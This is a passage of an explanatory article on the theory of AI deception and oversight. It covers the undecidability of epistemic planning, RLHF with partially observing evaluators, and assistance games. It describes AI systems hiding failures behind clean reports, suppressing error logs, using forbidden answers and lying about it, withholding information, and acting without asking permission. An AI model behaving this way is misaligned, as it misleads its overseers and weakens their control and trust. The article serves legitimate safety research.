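| 1 | yes | undecidable |
| 2 | no | undecidable |

Bolander adds that the first case becomes NP-complete if actions are limited to certain simple types, such as public and private announcements. The best upper bound he gives for the second is a running time that grows as a tower of n + 1 exponentials, where n is the depth of the goal.

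The third case was settled last. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) described it as open for years. Antonis Achilleos proved it undecidable in April 2026, in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*.

The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle about dominoes. Each domino has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to lay dominoes in a row, using each as often as necessary, so that the top and bottom halves spell the same string. For example, if domino A has 0 on top and 01 below, and domino B has 11 on top and 1 below, the row AB spells 011 on both halves. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

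Achilleos turns each set of dominoes into a planning problem. The epistemic state contains two paths of worlds that start from the actual world. One path spells the top string and the other spells the bottom string, with a world for each digit. A plan has two stages:

1. Each action adds a domino by extending both paths with the digits on its two halves.
2. After a special action ends the first stage, each action removes a 0 or a 1 from the end of both paths. If either path ends in a different digit, or has already run out, the action leaves a permanent mark of failure.

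The goal is to use at least one domino and end with both paths empty and no mark of failure. In the example, the plan adds A, adds B, ends the first stage, and then removes 1, 1 and 0. A plan exists exactly when the dominoes have a solution, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists could also solve the puzzle.

With two agents, the links along each path alternate between them, so a digit near the end of a long string lies many levels deep in what one agent thinks the other might consider possible. Each precondition concerns only the next link, but a sequence of actions can build and compare strings of any length, so limiting the depth of preconditions doesn't limit the depth of the beliefs that a plan creates.

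Achilleos suggests that the depth of preconditions may be the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions make the problem decidable. One restriction limits the length of the plan, and another requires that no two events in an action can happen in the same world. Under the second, each world pairs with at most one event, so the number of worlds cannot grow. It rules out the secret peek at the coin, because "the agent sees tails" and "nothing happens" are both possible in a world where the coin lies tails up. But the peek has preconditions of depth 0 and changes no facts, so it still falls in the PSPACE-complete case.

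Bolander and colleagues consider it more natural to limit how deeply the planner itself reasons about beliefs. Such a planner may miss plans that depend on beliefs nested beyond its limit, but an agent dealing with human overseers may seldom need such plans.

### What hardness means for oversight

These results apply to honest and deceptive goals alike. The plan existence problem covers any goal that the logic can express, whether that is for the overseer to believe the coin lies tails up or heads up. One can turn any planning problem into a problem about informing or misleading by adding a new overseer, to whom the agent can make a final report about an unrelated door only after reaching the original goal. The report is true if the new goal is for this overseer to have a true belief about the door, and false if the goal is a false belief. In either case, a plan exists exactly when the original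 problem has one, so both versions are undecidable in general.

The limit on preconditions doesn't separate honesty from lying either, because both have preconditions of depth 1. Announcing a fact t has the precondition Bₐt under a rule that agents may say only what they believe, and Bₐ¬t under a rule describing lies.

Undecidability is a bigger problem for someone auditing an agent than for an agent looking for a way to deceive. If a deceptive plan exists, breadth-first search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may never end, and no other method can certify in every case that the agent has no way to deceive its overseer. An auditor can still check every plan up to a given length or work with a decidable class of problems, but the result then covers only those plans or problems.

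Even for decidable problems, a complexity class describes the hardest cases, and an agent doesn't have to solve those. It can often choose among several useful false beliefs and several ways to create each one, and give up on any that take too long. An overseer who relies on computational difficulty to prevent deception therefore needs every useful option to be hard. The general problem is Σᵖ₂-complete, but the case of the two herding robots is easy, with only four worlds and a one-word solution.

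Planning for the false beliefs most relevant to oversight doesn't require the general framework. Engesser and colleagues designed a planning language that handles second-order false beliefs, such as an overseer's mistaken view of what the agent knows. They proved that deciding whether a plan exists in this language is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning, because each kind of problem can be translated into the other in polynomial time. They report that earlier versions of epistemic planning with this complexity typically excluded actions that make agents less certain, and so couldn't represent most false-belief tasks.

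Expectation-aware planning, which builds true explanations into a plan, is also PSPACE-complete. So in these restricted languages, planning to correct an overseer's beliefs is as hard in the worst case as planning to give the overseer a false belief about what the agent knows. Neither is harder than classical planning, which doesn't model anyone's beliefs.

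## Whether shared goals remove the reason to hide information

Dave's robot gained points when he approved its plan, whether or not the plan was good for him, so it had a reason not to mention the weak floor. A robot that shared Dave's goals would have told him, because a dangerous route would have been as bad for it as for him. Planning to mislead isn't reliably harder than planning to explain, so an agent's goals may be a better guide than its planning ability to whether it is honest or deceptive.

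Developers often try to give a system their goals by training it on people's judgements of its work, but this can reward hiding information if those people see only part of what the system did. Even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it works for can sometimes serve those goals best by hiding information from that person.

### Training on what an evaluator sees

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts at a task, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that these evaluators see everything the system does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when evaluators see only part of it.

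Let s be everything that happens in one attempt, G(s) its value to the evaluator, and o(s) the part that the evaluator sees. The belief function B(s′ | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s′ after seeing o. Evaluators can judge an attempt only by averaging over what might have happened, so training learns to value it at

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′),

where the sum covers every possible attempt s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its true value J is the average of G over the attempts it produces, and its apparent value J_obs is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policies with the highest J_obs, whatever their J.

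Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and an evaluator who sees a clean report thinks success is 90% likely. A system that hides a failure behind a clean report then scores 0.9 instead of 0. A system that succeeds also scores only 0.9 unless it proves the success.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time and reports failures | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
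| Succeeds 50% of the time and hides failures | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time, reports failures, and proves each success at a cost of 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

Training favours the policy that hides its failures, even though that policy succeeds least often. If the system cannot hide failures, training instead favours a policy that spends resources on proof, which the evaluator would be better off without.

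Lang and colleagues call these two problems deceptive inflation and overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimate and apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimate and true value are both lower. They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best. Neither definition requires the system to intend to mislead or to represent the evaluator's beliefs.

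Overjustification is defined more broadly than its name suggests. The policy that hides failures also meets the definition, simply because it has fewer successes for the evaluator to underrate.

### Trusting and suspicious evaluators

In an example by Lang and colleagues, the result depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. A system installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics processors. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The system can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same short log as not trying. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points.

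If the installation works half the time, the best policy is to try it with normal logging, which is worth 3.5 on average, compared with 3 for suppressing errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. They value that log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping after the driver and −5 for a hidden failure. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 4.5, so training favours it.

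Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, which is worth 1 but appears to the evaluator to be worth −4.4. Trying the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5 and appears to be worth the same, so training favours it. The system hides nothing, but it attempts an installation that will probably fail so that it doesn't look as if it is hiding something.

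Developers who know the evaluator's belief function can use it to interpret the feedback. In four tests with simulated evaluators, standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the belief function found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This correction can fail because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from the evaluator's comparisons that the evaluator values these two cases differently.

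Developers also rarely know what evaluators believe in this much detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling beliefs about a few important features of an attempt instead of the whole attempt. It mentions an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about this mistake could treat the evaluators' approval as evidence that they wanted the ball grasped.

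### Evidence from trained models

Lang and Forré also review experiments with language models. In one, a model altered a file without its simulated evaluator noticing, so that the evaluator believed a checklist was complete. In a study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating their answers and programs.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions using a search tool. The models also had access to the correct answers but weren't allowed to use them. They used them on less than 1% of questions before training, and on at least 99.7% after training that rewarded only task performance. They passed off the answer as the result of ordinary search on only 5% to 15% of questions, so training taught them to use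 the forbidden answers much more reliably than to lie about it.

Li and colleagues write that deception rose to nearly 100% on all tasks, but their results contradict this. In a role-playing task where a user asks about the model's hidden mistakes or motives, training raised deception in one model from 88% to 93% and lowered it in the other two, from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31%. A partial view makes it possible for training to reward deception, but whether it does depends on the task and the model.

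Li and colleagues also trained a monitor that had access to the full record of a model's actions and penalised the deception it found. The models then stopped using the forbidden answers. The monitor works by changing what the evaluation covers, so the models may still have no goal beyond scoring well.

Feedback can be flawed even when evaluators see everything that has already happened. *RLHS* (2025) points out that they can mispredict what will happen after they give their rating.

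### An assistant with the same goals

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, assume that the problem of goals has been solved. In their model, a human and an assistant act in a world that neither may see completely. Both receive the same reward, but it depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. Formally, the game specifies:

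- the possible states of the world, and the actions available to each player;
- how the actions change the state and what each player observes afterwards;
- a reward function R with a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences;
- a probability for each combination of starting state and θ, and a discount on later rewards.

Each player has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what that player has seen and done so far. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair gives a higher expected total reward.

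Sharing a reward can reverse the result of the CUDA example. In a version by Emmons and colleagues, the installation works half the time and logging is off by default. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it loses half a point on average, so the human doesn't. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation has worked, which gains half a point on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on and reveals its errors.

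Emmons and colleagues define hiding information by comparing signals. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who received only the first could generate the second from it, possibly by adding random noise, without knowing the state of the world. A full log is more informative than a copy without its error lines, because someone with the full log can delete those lines, but they can't be restored from the copy alone.

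An action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human a more informative signal. This definition covers more than concealment in the usual sense. A robot that gives a minimal explanation is interfering if it could have listed every difference between the two maps without losing any reward.

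### Three reasons to interfere

The first reason is to convey something only the assistant knows. A human asks for a list of the CUDA versions they could install. They can see which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If four versions are available and one is compatible, a human who picks at random from the full list has a 25% chance of success. If the assistant removes the other three, the human always succeeds. Every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference, even though the human takes the list at face value.

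This reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can freely send the human everything it has observed. In either case, some optimal pair has no interfering actions. Such communication also makes planning easier. Finding an optimal pair is NEXPTIME-hard in general, but PSPACE-complete once both players share all their information. However, Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to persist in practice, because real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

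The second reason to hide information is to find out what the human prefers. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about which company made the CPU. The assistant doesn't know these preferences and will later have to choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer on the human's behalf.

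Suppose the first two computers both have CPUs. The human's choice will reveal only which manufacturer they prefer. But the assistant can make one of the computers look like it has a GPU, and the choice will then reveal whether the human prefers CPUs or GPUs, which matters more. The first choice is worth 1 point if the human gets the CPU they prefer, and the later one is worth 10 if the assistant picks the right kind of computer. If all preferences are equally likely, being honest earns the pair 1 + 5 = 6 points on average, while the trick earns them 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

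The human could make the trick unnecessary by using the first choice as a code, for example by taking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs". But the two would have to agree on the code beforehand, and the human would have to be willing to give up the better CPU. Telling the assistant what they prefer would be simpler. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can send each other everything they know, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference and no such codes. A channel only from the assistant to the human isn't enough in this example, because the human has the missing information.

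The third reason is that people make mistakes. In one example, a human has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which reveals both values, or a summary that identifies the better setting without giving the values. The summary counts as interference because anyone could write it from the manual.

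Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of error, called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose an option with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected value).

The human makes fewer mistakes when β is higher, and more when less is at stake. With β = 1, a human who reads the manual picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and earns 3.86 on average. A human who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average.

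The gain is less than 2%, and it comes entirely from keeping the human from finding out that the choice hardly matters. It disappears for people who make more mistakes. With β = 0.5, the human earns 3.71 with the manual and 3.52 with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that sufficiently error-prone people in this model do at least as well with the extra information. A perfectly rational human would earn 4 either way, so the assistant would have no reason to interfere. Messages wouldn't help here, since neither player has private information to send.

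### When the human knows the assistant's policy

A human who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions from the CUDA list can learn from the shorter list that every version on it is compatible, even though removing versions seems to destroy information. Emmons and colleagues therefore introduce a second definition, which compares whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy would have had the same effects on the world and on rewards but would have given more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant follows. The assistant with the CUDA list doesn't interfere by this definition.

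Every partially observable assistance game provably has an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level. The proof starts with an optimal pair and replaces the assistant's policy with a more informative one. The human can ignore the extra information and act as before, so the new pair gets at least as much reward. At each step, one of the optimal policies leaves the human with the least uncertainty, and no other policy with the same effects can be more informative.

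The theorem guarantees only that one such pair exists. Other optimal pairs may interfere, and the pair that doesn't interfere may require the human to use a code, as in the choice between computers. The theorem also doesn't apply to the human who reads the manual and makes mistakes, because that human isn't playing optimally.

Knowing the policy also protects the human from being systematically wrong. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant interferes. Things the human considers 70% likely are then true about 70% of the time. If the policy changes between games, the human needs to know the initial policy and the rule for changing it. A human who is unsure about the policy can still form calibrated beliefs if their initial probabilities for the possible policies are calibrated.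 Emmons and colleagues don't call this interference deception because it leaves a human with calibrated beliefs uncertain rather than systematically wrong.

The same knowledge would fix the training problem. An evaluator who knew that a system succeeded half the time and always sent a clean report would value each report at 0.5, which is the policy's true value. The same evaluator would assign a value of 1 to a clean report from the policy that reports its failures, so training would favour that policy, which averages 0.8. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic. Even a calibrated evaluator can't tell which clean reports conceal failures, and this matters if someone is about to run the programs.

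### An experiment on private information

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding information has both a drawback and a benefit. A human picks one of five products. Each product has two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first score, and the assistant sees the second score for some of the products. The assistant can't reveal these scores, but it can hide products from the human. Its best approach is to hide the products with the lowest expected second scores.

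In 30,000 simulated games for each setting, an assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid. An assistant that could see more of the second scores did best by hiding more products, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which left the human no choice, even though the assistant could see only two of the second scores.

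The trade-off is easiest to see when the human always picks the visible product with the highest first score, because the average values can then be calculated exactly.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second scores | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell the human all five second scores, the human could add them to the first scores and earn 1.48 on average. Hiding products is therefore a poor substitute for telling the human what the assistant knows. The simulation supports the theory for one artificial game, but no people took part.

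### How realistic the assumptions are

All these results depend on how well the model of the human fits real people. The manual example works only if people often choose the worse setting even after learning which is better, just because the difference is small. An assistant with an inaccurate model of human error could, while trying to help, withhold information that the human would have used well, and the human might never find out.

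Knowing the policy is a strong assumption too. Nobody can read a large language model's policy as a list of rules, and its past behaviour is an unreliable guide if it acts differently when nobody is watching. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how much can depend on this even when the goals are the same. A warehouse robot discovers that a shelf is about to collapse. Its operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's next move is dangerous. The move is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so the operator expects it to be worth

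0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let it go ahead. The robot can ask for approval, at a cost of 100. If the operator doesn't take the question as a warning, they will approve the move anyway and the robot will have wasted the 100. The robot therefore says nothing and brings down the shelf.

If both know that the robot asks only when there is danger, the operator can tell from the question that the move should be stopped. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 points per move on average, even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that its operator is the kind who would stop a dangerous move. Without this understanding, the operator may have to learn from accidents. This robot has only one way to communicate, but a robot that could describe the broken shelf would avoid much of the problem if the operator believed it.

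The assistant needs similar knowledge about the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what an assistant should infer from a human's action depends on the human's whole policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for the two to learn to coordinate over repeated rounds. They learn faster if they first agree on a code that links the human's actions to the assistant's policies, but shared goals don't provide such a code.

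The assumption of a shared reward is the hardest to check. An assistance game starts with a list of goals that the human might have, and the assistant can't learn a goal that isn't on it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a single environment, but someone still has to specify them. When evaluators see only part of a system's work, RLHF, a common way of teaching a system what people want, rewards how good the work looks to them (J_obs) rather than how good it is (J).

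A shared reward also doesn't ensure that the assistant lets the human decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works properly on either the old or the new version of the human's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the human knows which version they have. The table shows the value of running the code.

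| Human's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks permission, the human does best by refusing on the old system and agreeing on the new one, which earns 1 point on average. The two do better if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new one. This earns 1.75 points on average, because code for the old version does little harm on the wrong system. A perfectly rational human would want the assistant to follow this policy, although it takes away their chance to stop the code in half of all cases.

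Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the human without loss if the human knows everything it knows. But giving the human only some of the missing information, or adding a limited channel for messages, can make the optimal assistant defer less often.

An overseer who finds a suppressed error message can't tell from that alone whether the agent hid it to protect its score or to simplify the overseer's decision. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could show users when they interfere and let them override it. Users would then know more about the system's policy and regain their choice, but a system that optimized only for its score would have an incentive to leave some of its interference out of these notices.
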